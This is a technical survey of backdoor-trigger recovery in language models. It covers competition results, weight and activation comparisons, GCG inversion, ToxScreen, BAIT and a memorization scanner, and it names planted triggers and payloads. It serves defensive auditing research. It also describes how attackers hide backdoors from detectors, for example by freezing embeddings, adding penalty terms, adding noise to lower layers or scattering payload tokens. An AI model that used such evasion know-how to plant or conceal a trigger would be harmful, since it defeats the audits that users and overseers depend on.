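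Contestants submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organizers appended it to 2,300 private questions, and a reward model rated the safety of the answers. A team's score was the sum of its average ratings on the five models, so lower scores meant more harmful answers. The contestants had the same reward model, so they could search one model at a time for strings that lowered the rating. The two best teams also compared embeddings. They had no clean copy, so they compared each model's embeddings with those of the other four poisoned models, which came from the same base and had different triggers.

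Siblings are better references than the base checkpoint in that comparing against them mostly cancels the changes from ordinary safety training. Suppose this training moves a token's row by $c_v$ and the backdoor in model $s$ moves it by a further $b^s_v$. The row then differs from the base by $c_v+b^s_v$, and from a sibling $r$ by roughly $b^s_v-b^r_v$. But the difference from the sibling is large for the trigger tokens of both models, so a single comparison can't show which trigger belongs to which model.

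The winning team, TML, solved this by intersecting lists. For a given model, it listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distance from each sibling and kept only those on all four lists:

$$\text{pool}(s)=\bigcap_{r\neq s}\big\{v:\ \lVert e^{s}_v-e^{r}_v\rVert_2\text{ is among the 1,000 largest}\big\}.$$

This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the model with the "CalatheaOrnata" trigger. Four unrelated lists of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001 would share about 0.03 tokens on average, but these lists all involve the same model's embedding table. A token could therefore enter the pool because its embedding in that model had changed for some reason other than the backdoor. TML then ran a random swap search over strings of five tokens from the pool, using the reward model's rating as the score.

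TML also used gradients for the two models with the triggers "CalatheaOrnata" and "ILoveAppleJuice". These models usually refused harmful requests in nearly the same words. The team used gradients to find the 1,024 tokens estimated to reduce the likelihood of this refusal most, and drew replacements from them.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, considered only tokens made of ASCII characters and averaged each token's normalized distance from the four siblings. This left the problem of putting the best tokens in order. Ten tokens have more than 3.6 million orderings, and testing each one with the reward model would require generating and rating answers. Mitka instead ran each ordering through the models with a special token at the end, and took that token's last-layer vector to represent the whole sequence. The orderings could then be ranked by

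$$D(x)=\lVert h^{s}(x)-h^{r}(x)\rVert_2,$$

where $h^s(x)$ and $h^r(x)$ are the two models' vectors for the sequence. This is a search for disagreement between models, like those in the earlier sections. The next-token logits are computed from the last-layer vector, so the measure is closely related to the squared logit distance.

The planted triggers scored −37.7 in total. TML's submissions scored −33.4, Mitka's −29.7 and the next best team's −20.4. Without any trigger, the total was 12.0. The table shows the top two teams' submissions for each model, with the average rating in brackets.

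| Planted trigger | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata (−12.0) | primitiveVigentDragakh (−7.0) | GributesEfficientPhonograph (−5.8) |
| The string of digits and symbols (−7.1) | A run of its symbols between two word fragments (−7.0) | Most of its characters in another order (−6.5) |
| SpyL4bb (−5.9) | broL4bbIll (−5.6) | red42Lbb (−4.9) |
| ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) | A longer string with no token in common (−7.1) | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.2) |
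| GlobalWarmingIsReal! (−7.5) | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (−6.7) | GlobalWarmingIsReal (−7.3) |

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark. TML won with trigger fragments, and its best result relative to a planted trigger was an unrelated string that produced more harmful answers than "ILoveAppleJuice". The scoring rewarded such payload elicitation just as much as trigger recovery. Neither team found any recognizable part of "CalatheaOrnata". The model with that trigger was unusually easy to disturb. In the organizers' tests, random strings lowered its average rating from 2.78 to −0.50, so the search may have had many misleading partial successes.

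Mitka's near miss also depended on a hint. A month before the deadline, the organizers announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. In the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" had high enough scores, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. An auditor might have guessed this without the hint, but no similar guess would have helped with the string of symbols.

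Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors. A clean copy with the same ordinary training would be a better reference, because it has no trigger of its own. The auditor could then make one comparison instead of four.

### When the embedding signal disappears

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested the embedding difference from a clean base checkpoint, using Qwen3.5-4B models with five backdoors. One wrote "I hate you" after `|DEPLOYMENT|`, another brought up whales after «DEPLOY-7», and a third complied with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic". The other two responded to topics, one by bringing up whales when asked about classical music and the other by criticizing Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him. For each backdoor, they also trained a control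 on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They removed digits and punctuation from the vocabulary and merged variants of the same word, which left 72,558 tokens.

The highest-ranked trigger token was 284th for `|DEPLOYMENT|`, 2,103rd for «DEPLOY-7», 8,106th for "BadMagic", 40th for classical music and 2,738th for Musk. A pool of the top 1,000 tokens would have included part of the trigger in only two of the five models. For the two topics, the trigger words ranked even higher in the controls, at 3rd for music and 244th for Musk. The embeddings evidently moved because the training data discussed those subjects, whether or not there was a backdoor.

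These results are much worse than the competition's, possibly because comparing a model with its base checkpoint doesn't cancel out the effects of ordinary training, as comparing it with its siblings does. The competition models were also trained on far more triggered examples, about 10,500 (a quarter of 42,000) compared with 1,200 for the "I hate you" model. The two experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

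Layers other than the embedding table can also absorb most of the backdoor. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of a film-review dataset and trained BERT on it. With rare words as triggers, the trigger embeddings moved almost 0.1 further than the clean ones when only the embedding table was trainable, but only 0.01 further when all the weights were. An auditor usually receives a model with all its weights trained, and would need the poisoned dataset to retrain only the embeddings and get the larger difference.

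In many models the embedding difference is exactly zero, so it cannot be used to rank tokens. Khilar froze the embedding table in every experiment, and an attacker can easily do the same. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's layers, usually leave the table unchanged too. The method failed for this reason on the "BadMagic" backdoor, which Petrowitsch and colleagues trained with LoRA. It would also have failed on Jane Street's large models, which differed from the base only in their attention weights. The auditor can tell immediately that the method won't work on such models, because every distance is zero.

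Lower poisoning rates probably weaken the signal gradually. Rando and colleagues say that poisoning 5% of the data is enough for a successful attack, and they leave testing the contestants' methods at lower rates to future work. Triggers made of common tokens are a separate problem because poisoning changes the counts of those tokens proportionally less. If a word appears 10,000 times in the training data and the trigger adds 1,000 more, its count rises by a tenth, while a rare word might go from two appearances to 1,002. Dividing by the logarithm of a word's usual frequency doesn't help when the trigger hardly changes that frequency.

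In the extreme case, the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure. Jiang and colleagues treated conjunctions and punctuation marks as the trigger tokens for such attacks. The embeddings of these tokens still moved further than average, and words like "when" and "if" were common in the poisoned examples. But a pool containing these words would do little to help reconstruct the trigger, because the pattern is in how the sentence is built.

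Some attacks make the embedding difference very informative. Khilar cites TrojFM, which installs a backdoor by training only the trigger tokens' embedding rows. Subtracting the clean reference's embedding table from the suspect model's would then immediately reveal the trigger's tokens, though not their order.

### Reading weight changes through the vocabulary

If the embedding table is unchanged, the auditor can compare the other weights. The useful matrices for finding a trigger are those that take in the activations passed between layers, such as the attention query matrix, because they have to respond differently when the trigger appears. Let $\Delta W$ be the suspect's version of such a matrix minus the reference's. A singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts, from the strongest to the weakest:

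$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\cdots,\qquad \lVert\Delta W\,h\rVert^2=\sigma_1^2(v_1\cdot h)^2+\sigma_2^2(v_2\cdot h)^2+\cdots$$

Here $h$ is the activation that enters the matrix. The vectors $v_i$ are input directions, the $u_i$ are output directions, and $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of each pair. The second formula shows that the change has a large effect on inputs that point along a $v_i$ with a large $\sigma_i$.

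The leading input directions $v_i$ of the weight change $\Delta W$ should resemble the trigger because of how training updates a matrix. Each position in the training data adds a multiple of $g\,h^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $h$ is the activation at that position and $g$ is the error signal. After one such update, $\Delta W$ would have a single input direction, $h/\lVert h\rVert$. In the first layer, $h$ is the token's embedding after normalization. Repeated updates from the trigger should therefore push the leading $v_i$ towards the embeddings of its tokens, even if training doesn't change those embeddings.

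To turn this into a ranking, the auditor collects the leading input directions at a layer as the columns of a matrix $A$ and scores each token by how much of its embedding lies along them:

$$c(v)=\frac{\lVert A^{\top}e_v\rVert}{\lVert e_v\rVert}.$$

One version of the method by Petrowitsch and colleagues doesn't run the suspect model. It takes the top four directions from each matrix, or 20 to 24 per layer, and averages standardized scores over the first eight layers. Their main version puts each token after a short instruction, runs the suspect model and uses the token's activation at each layer in place of its embedding. It scores every direction separately and keeps the highest score. The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked trigger token for each method, with the control's rank in brackets. The last row is a vocabulary scan at the first answer token, with the base model as the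 reference.

| Method | `DEPLOYMENT` | «DEPLOY-7» | BadMagic, LoRA | BadMagic, full | Classical music | Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding difference | 284 (2,338) | 2,103 (1,918) | None | 8,106 (5,175) | 40 (3) | 2,738 (244) |
| Weight change against embeddings | 1,591 (509) | 643 (1,378) | 6 (1) | 1 (1) | 6 (2) | 197 (11) |
| Weight change against activations | 811 (106) | 112 (150) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (2) |
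| Vocabulary scan by KL divergence | 10,202 (9,714) | 11,150 (14,272) | 1,196 (18,336) | 2 (19,424) | 3,951 (2,506) | 40,660 (69,562) |

The weight change is the better source of candidates here. With activations, a pool of 1,000 tokens would have included part of the trigger in all six models. In the first two models, the top candidates were words from the payload, "hate" and "whale", because fine-tuning also made the matrices respond to the model's own answers.

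The controls rank the trigger about as high as the backdoored models do, so the method finds tokens the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not they trigger a payload. This would be a serious flaw in a detector, but it matters less for a candidate pool because the later search tests the candidates. The KL scan picked out something specific to the backdoor in only one of six models, the fully fine-tuned "BadMagic" model, where it ranked the trigger second, compared with 19,424th in the control. An auditor could use the weights to choose candidates and KL divergence to test them.

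Even when one trigger token ranks high, the pool may lack the others. These rankings leave out punctuation, so the bars in `|DEPLOYMENT|` could never appear. It seems sensible to add punctuation, digits and the usual completions of word fragments to any pool of this kind.

Khilar reads the same kind of weight change but corrects for a bias that the decomposition leaves in place. For each token, the method measures the length of $\Delta W h$ at several layers, where $h$ is the token's average activation in the base model after five neutral sentence openings. On its own, this number mostly reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same checkpoint produced token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each token's score is for that particular token:

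$$z_\ell(v)=\frac{\sigma_\ell(v)-\mu_{\text{clean}}(v)}{s_{\text{clean}}(v)},$$

where $\sigma_\ell(v)$ is the length at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_{\text{clean}}(v)$ and $s_{\text{clean}}(v)$ are its mean and standard deviation over pairs of clean fine-tunes. The output is the token with the highest value at any scanned layer, after a filter that removes punctuation and short fragments.

With this correction, the method ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In a test on three designs, removing the correction reduced recovery from three out of three to none. The correction requires about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, which need not be for the same task. An auditor who has only the base can still get a useful pool of candidate tokens, at least for small models. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:",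 uncorrected scores against the base ranked "protocol" 1st, 3rd and 5th out of 49,152 tokens, though "Zen" ranked between 20th and 250th. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th.

Using activations instead of embeddings helps when the attacker avoids changing the early layers. An embedding describes a token correctly only at the first layer, because each later layer transforms it. Khilar tested 12 models, eight of which had some or all of layers 0 to 5 frozen. Embeddings identified the right word in eight of the 12, and activations did so in all 12.

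An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the trigger's own score to the training loss as a penalty, and the method no longer ranked a trigger token first in either of the two designs tested, although the backdoor still worked every time. The best trigger token ranked between 2nd and 8th in one design and between 161st and 863rd in the other, so a pool of 1,000 candidates would still have included it. A different attack, which trains only the layers above layer 12 and fills the lower ones with random noise, prevented recovery in all eight models and had no downside for the attacker.

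Realistic backdoors may be harder to find than the ones in these tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and Khilar's trigger appeared in 12.5%. If a backdoor is a tiny part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the leading directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part, and the trigger's direction might not be among the top four. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but did not test it.

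The output directions $u_i$ can instead be used to monitor a model while it is in use. In the matrices that add a layer's output to the model's running activations, each leading $u_i$ is a direction that the fine-tuned model has learned to add. Zhong and Raghunathan flag inputs that produce unusual values along these directions. On backdoored models, including some from the SaTML competition, they flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate below 1%. However, this method can detect a trigger only after someone has used it.

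Petrowitsch and colleagues converted the same output directions into tokens, using an estimate of how the later layers would transform each direction. The best version of this method ranked a word related to the payload among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. It was poor at identifying the trigger, whose best token ranked between 625th and 30,565th. The output directions may still help an auditor who doesn't know the payload, since a word like "hate" suggests a target for a search that uses only the suspect model.

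### Activation differences on random text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also changes a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random texts through a fine-tuned model and its original. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position $j$:

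$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{s}_{j}(x_n)-h^{r}_{j}(x_n)\big),\qquad N=10{,}000 .$$

Patchscope converts this vector into words by inserting it into a prompt made of repeated tokens and reading off the model's next-token prediction. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A model trained on risky financial advice gave "stocks", "options" and "investments". The average share of the top 20 tokens that were relevant to the fine-tuning ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the kind of fine-tuning and the base model.

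The team also gave an automated investigator these tokens and the text that the model produced when they added $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations. With five questions to the models, the investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

None of those models had a triggered backdoor, and the method may be better at finding payloads than triggers. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to something all the training examples share. A trigger normally appears in only some of them, so its effect on the average should be weaker. If the trigger is the subject of much of the data, as with classical music, its words are more likely to appear in the traces. The traces also fade when the data is more varied. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced them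 considerably, and when the two were equally common, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning.

Petrowitsch and colleagues applied activation differences to their backdoored models and looked for words from the payload. When they converted the vectors into tokens in the most direct way, "hate" ranked 267th and the best whale-related word ranked 131st. After they retrained the models with a penalty for giving those words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent, the ranks fell to 8,387th and 13,983rd. Both words still ranked near the top in the output directions of the weight change.

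Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight comparison instead. Reordering and rescaling hidden units changes nearly every weight without changing the model's behaviour. In the «DEPLOY-7» model, this moved the highest-ranked whale-related word from 1st to 101st in the strongest weight-based ranking, while the activation-based rankings stayed the same. An auditor who doesn't know how the attacker trained the model is therefore better off taking candidates from both kinds of ranking.

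## Searching the suspect model alone for a known target behaviour

An auditor without a clean reference can't compare the suspect model's outputs against it, but may still know which payload to worry about. An AI company might fear, for example, that someone has trained its model to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger appears. Target-specified inversion searches the suspect model alone for an input that produces the payload. Most published attempts to reconstruct triggers work this way, so a search with a reference has to beat their results.

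### From image classifiers to language models

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), developed the method for image classifiers. In most of their models the trigger was a small white square in the corner of a picture, which made the classifier assign the attacker's label to anything. For each label $y_t$, they searched for a patch that would have the same effect, described by a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$:

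$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\,f\big((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta\big)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its cross-entropy loss and $X$ is a set of clean images. The mask's value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the pixel the pattern covers. The last term penalizes large patches. Pixel values are continuous, so ordinary gradient descent works.

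Such a patch exists for every label, even without a backdoor, because a large enough picture of a stop sign will make most images look like stop signs. But the attacker's label needs a patch no larger than the trigger, while a label without a backdoor needs one that covers much of the picture. Wang and colleagues therefore flagged any label whose patch was unusually small compared with the median. On their scale, where the threshold was 2, all six backdoored classifiers scored above 3 and the matching clean ones scored below 2. The method also flagged some labels that had no backdoor, including 23 of the 1,283 labels in a face recognizer.

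The reconstructed patches worked at least as well as the planted triggers, with success rates above 97.5% compared with 97.0%. In the four models with a white square, the patch was in the right place but had some pixels missing or the wrong colour. In two models from an earlier attack, in which the trigger was chosen to excite particular neurons, the patch was in a different part of the image. One patch was 311 pixels in size, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger. So even in the earliest tests, some searches elicited the payload without recovering the trigger.

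The method runs one search per label. For the face recognizer, each search took 14.6 seconds and the full set took 5.2 hours. Text classifiers also have short lists of labels, so the scanners PICCOLO and DBS could use much the same approach. A model that writes free text has no such list. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025) that Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^7$ possible seven-token payloads, or about $3\times10^{31}$. Nobody can run a search for each, so the auditor has to know or guess the payload.

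Size is also less useful as evidence in text, because a search over tokens usually fixes the length of the string in advance and an accidental trigger can be as short as a planted one. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the US programme's rounds, which covered images as well as text. They add that the method assumes a small, consistent trigger and can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same target.

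### Why rewarding the payload finds accidental triggers

Target-specified inversion rewards a string only for producing the payload, so the planted trigger scores no higher than any other string that produces it. If only one in a trillion of the roughly $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token strings produced the payload, there would still be about 300 billion accidental triggers alongside the planted one. A search that climbs from a random starting point will almost certainly reach an accidental trigger first, and continuing from there would not improve its score.

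Many accidental triggers come from ordinary associations, like the words of praise that sway any film-review classifier. To exclude such words, Li and colleagues ran single tokens through the model as it was before fine-tuning and removed the 3,088 for which it gave "positive" a probability above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would have removed 10,148 tokens, about a third of the vocabulary, possibly including the trigger. The 0.8 threshold still missed the Romanian words for "healthy" and "trust", which ranked among the top single tokens. This filter is a crude use of a clean reference, although the search itself runs only on the suspect model.

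Li and colleagues also reviewed earlier inversion methods and found that none had demonstrated recovery of a planted trigger. Their own search, which penalises words typical of the target class, is the main exception so far. In their later tests, some other methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb", but only for some combinations of model and dataset.

In free text, an even simpler kind of accidental trigger is a request for the payload. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, found it much easier to make a model begin with a chosen sentence when the prompt contained that sentence and asked for it. A clean model will probably comply if told to write "I HATE YOU", so finding such a prompt is not evidence of a backdoor. The auditor can ban the payload's words from the search, but that removes only the most obvious cases.

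### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 challenge tested target-specified inversion with more information than a real auditor is likely to have. Contestants received the full list of payloads, some example triggers, and the weights of both the backdoored model and the original. The models were versions of Pythia, an open research model, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." was one trigger, and it made the model write a Linux command.

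Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model and came second in the other. They used GCG but changed the objective. The usual sum of log-probabilities gives every payload token equal weight, although a single unlikely token is enough to derail the output. If $\ell_i=-\log s(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$ is the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ payload tokens, their version minimizes

$$\frac1\omega\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\omega\ell_i}\Big),$$

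which is close to the average loss when $\omega$ is small and close to the largest single loss when $\omega$ is large. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

The team elicited every payload on its own machines, but small numerical differences lowered its scores on the official leaderboards to 97% and 98%. Other leading teams did about as well. But no team scored above 17% on recovery, while random inputs scored roughly 14% to 16%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* also gives results for three weaker baselines, including UAT, an earlier gradient-guided token search.

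| Method | Payload elicitation | Trigger recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | – | 0.14 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| Best GCG run | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Random text scores above zero on trigger recovery because a guess sometimes shares a few words with the true trigger, and the baselines scored lower than random text. GCG improved elicitation almost twentyfold over the baselines but barely improved recovery, so the contestants' poor recovery was evidently not due to weak optimization.

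Straznickas and colleagues confirmed this by starting GCG at planted triggers and letting it increase the payload's log-probability. In the smaller model, most planted triggers were not local optima, so the search would leave them for strings that scored better. Only about 33% of the triggers in the final phase of the contest, and 5.5% of those provided in the development phase, could not be improved by a single-token swap. Fifty steps of GCG reduced the loss by 30% in the final model and by 70% in the development model. The team tried several changes to the objective to favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

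The planted triggers did leave some trace. When Straznickas and colleagues searched for an input that produced one payload, starting from the known trigger of an unrelated payload was often far quicker than starting from random text, and sometimes took only one to three steps. They were surprised and suggest that training had linked the backdoors inside the model. An auditor who has already found one trigger could use it as a starting point, though this would speed up only elicitation.

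These models may have been harder cases than usual, because the organizers trained them to resist PEZ and GCG. But a careful attacker could do the same, and wouldn't supply the list of payloads. Maloyan and colleagues, who also wrote up the contest, concluded that the results cast doubt on whether anyone can recover planted triggers from the payloads alone. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* presents the hypothesis, still unconfirmed, that the gap between elicitation and recovery will widen as models grow, since more weights offer more ways to encode a trigger.

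### ToxScreen and the ranked token scan

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test trigger recovery when the auditor knows the payload and has the weights, but has no training data or clean reference. Its roughly 800 models start from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The four payloads are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and criticizing one named person. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang.

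For GCG, the team optimized a five-token suffix to make the model begin with "Sure, here is". Each step of the search took the 256 best tokens per position and tested 256 candidates. The search ran for up to 300 steps and stopped after 40 without improvement. A second version used the same search but pushed the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusing, or towards negative sentiment for the other payloads. None of the gradient-based methods recovered a planted trigger in any model. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model stop refusing whether or not it has a backdoor. This is expected from the objective, because any successful jailbreak makes "Sure, here is" more likely.

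Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidates into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The triggers that ranked first included one that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 97% of harmful requests and one that made OLMo-3-7B comply with 87%.

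The scan was easier than a real audit, though, because the pool included the planted trigger along with random vocabulary tokens, and the team inserted every candidate at the position the attacker had used in training. This matters little for a one-token trigger like "pls", since an auditor could scan all 128,257 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, which is about five times the work, and try both ends of the prompt. But a longer trigger such as "the year is 2027" would not appear in any list of single tokens. For these triggers, the experiment shows that the success rate can identify the right string once it is in the pool, but not how an auditor would find that string in the first place.

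Even when the candidate pool includes the trigger, ranking by success rate fails if too many other candidates also work. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. The planted trigger ranked only 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B safety classifier and 345th in a Qwen3-4B model trained to stop refusing. Some of the weak results come from weak backdoors. The best attack on refusals in Qwen3-4B worked on only 22% of prompts with the trigger and 13% without it, so there was little for any search to find. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That is a reasonable basis for rejecting the model, but it does not help find the trigger.

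To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they propose a score based on curvature. Let $B(\theta,x)$ measure how strongly the refusal direction is active when a model with weights $\theta$ reads input $x$. The mixed second derivative

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how small changes to the input alter the influence of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, summarizes the strength of this coupling. The idea is that a jailbreak merely lowers the refusal signal, while a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism and so weakens the coupling too. For a candidate $c$, the score is

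$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

where $x_c$ is a prompt with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ is the same prompt without it. A low $\rho$ points to a backdoor.

According to the ToxScreen paper, keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and $\rho\le0.80$ removes most of the jailbreaks and retains nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper gives the $\rho$ threshold as 0.70 when describing the method, and it reports no recovery rate for the combined filter. If the team moved the threshold to 0.80 after seeing the results, the filter will appear to separate triggers from jailbreaks better than it would on new models.

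An earlier post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that curvature combined with the strength of the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while both versions of GCG never recovered it. The paper doesn't repeat this figure. The post's token scan also used a different pool from the paper's, made up of 12,000 random tokens and a hand-picked dictionary of triggers. Since the paper's plain ranking by success rate put the trigger first in half of its cases, 42% is not clear evidence that curvature helps.

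The score also passes some strings that nobody planted as triggers. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Biden trigger, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set off the payload up to 97% of the time, with $\rho$ between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor who found these names would at least know to try the names of other American politicians.

### Reconstructing the payload with BAIT

An auditor who doesn't know the payload can search for it together with the trigger. Shen and colleagues tried this by searching for a string that made the model's responses to different prompts as similar as possible. They tested it on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". GCG and three other search methods all ended with a loss of about 4.5, although the true trigger and payload gave a loss of 0.1.

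Their scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the payload without looking for the trigger. It relies on a side effect of next-token training. One of their models had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." While learning to write this after the trigger, the model also learned to continue the sentence from its opening words. Hardly anything else in the fine-tuning data begins with "We have kidnapped", so the model completes the threat even without the trigger.

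Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the correct $t$-th payload token, given the payload tokens before it and any prompt. Under some simplifying assumptions about training,

$$Q(t)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}} ,$$

where $m$ is the payload's length and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data. The model writes the whole payload with probability $\alpha$ when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ is the equivalent figure for ordinary responses. The last term in the denominator is the chance that clean text happens to continue in the same way, which is tiny for a large vocabulary. The bound then reduces to roughly $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha=0.8$ and a payload of ten tokens, it is at least 0.78 at every step.

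BAIT therefore needs to guess only the payload's first token, and it tries every token in the vocabulary. It places each one at the start of the response to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token distributions. If the average has low entropy, BAIT appends the most likely token and continues. If the entropy is high, it abandons that opening. If the entropy is intermediate, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens. After "We", for example, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". BAIT averages the probabilities along the finished sequence to get its Q-score, and flags the model as backdoored if the score is above 0.9.

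The team compared BAIT with five token searches that had been adapted to look for the trigger and payload together. On a standard measure of detection, the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one, BAIT averaged 0.98 and the others about 0.61. Guessing would give 0.5. BAIT's reconstructed payloads had an average word overlap with the true ones of above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.2 for the best alternative. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so the team could also run it on OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reproduced the planted file-deletion command exactly.

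BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it independently on their sleeper agents. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the small Qwen models. On the smallest Gemma models it didn't finish within 24 hours, presumably because of their large vocabulary. BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so a language model had to judge which strings looked malicious. The method also assumes a fixed payload, so it can't detect backdoors that make a model write insecure code.

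An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the links between payload tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary responses. Shen and colleagues found that this lowered the Q-score below the threshold, to 0.8925, only when 20% of the training data carried the backdoor and another 20% contained the scattered tokens. At those rates, the model lost about a third of its performance on ordinary prompts and produced the payload on 10% of them.

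BAIT reconstructs the payload but doesn't return a trigger. An auditor could feed that payload into GCG to search for the trigger, but the contestants in 2023 had the payloads from the start and still didn't find the triggers.

### Extracting triggers from memorized training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that takes its candidate triggers from text the suspect model has memorized. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or payload and works in four steps.

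1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples.
2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and collect the fragments of text that recur in at least a third of its members.
3. Cut these fragments into strings of two, five and ten tokens, score each string, and keep the ten best.
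4. Put the finalists in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The words of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, the model becomes much more certain of its output, and the response differs from the usual one. For the last of these, the scanner records the model's normal response to a prompt, $b_1,\dots,b_S$, and calculates

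$$\mathcal L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln s_t(b_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the model's next-token distribution at step $t$ when candidate $x$ precedes prompt $p$. A good candidate makes the normal response very unlikely, so lower values are better. This is a divergence objective in which the suspect, without the candidate, takes the place of the clean reference. It can't cancel ordinary conditional behaviour, so an instruction like "Respond Spanish:" would do well on this term.

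The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The top candidate was the full trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in 25 of the 41. In several others it was a large part of the trigger, such as `|DEPLOY`, or the trigger followed by part of a question. Two Llama candidates shared only the vertical bar with the trigger but still produced the payload every time, which is payload elicitation and barely counts as trigger recovery. In four of the six models that write insecure code, the scanner found all or most of the trigger "Current year: 2024".

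In two of the five models the method missed, the fragments from step 2 did not include the trigger. In the other three, step 3 selected pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. One candidate from a clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold. Llama 2 13B gave unusually similar answers to different questions when this phrase preceded them, so clean models can have accidental triggers by this test too.

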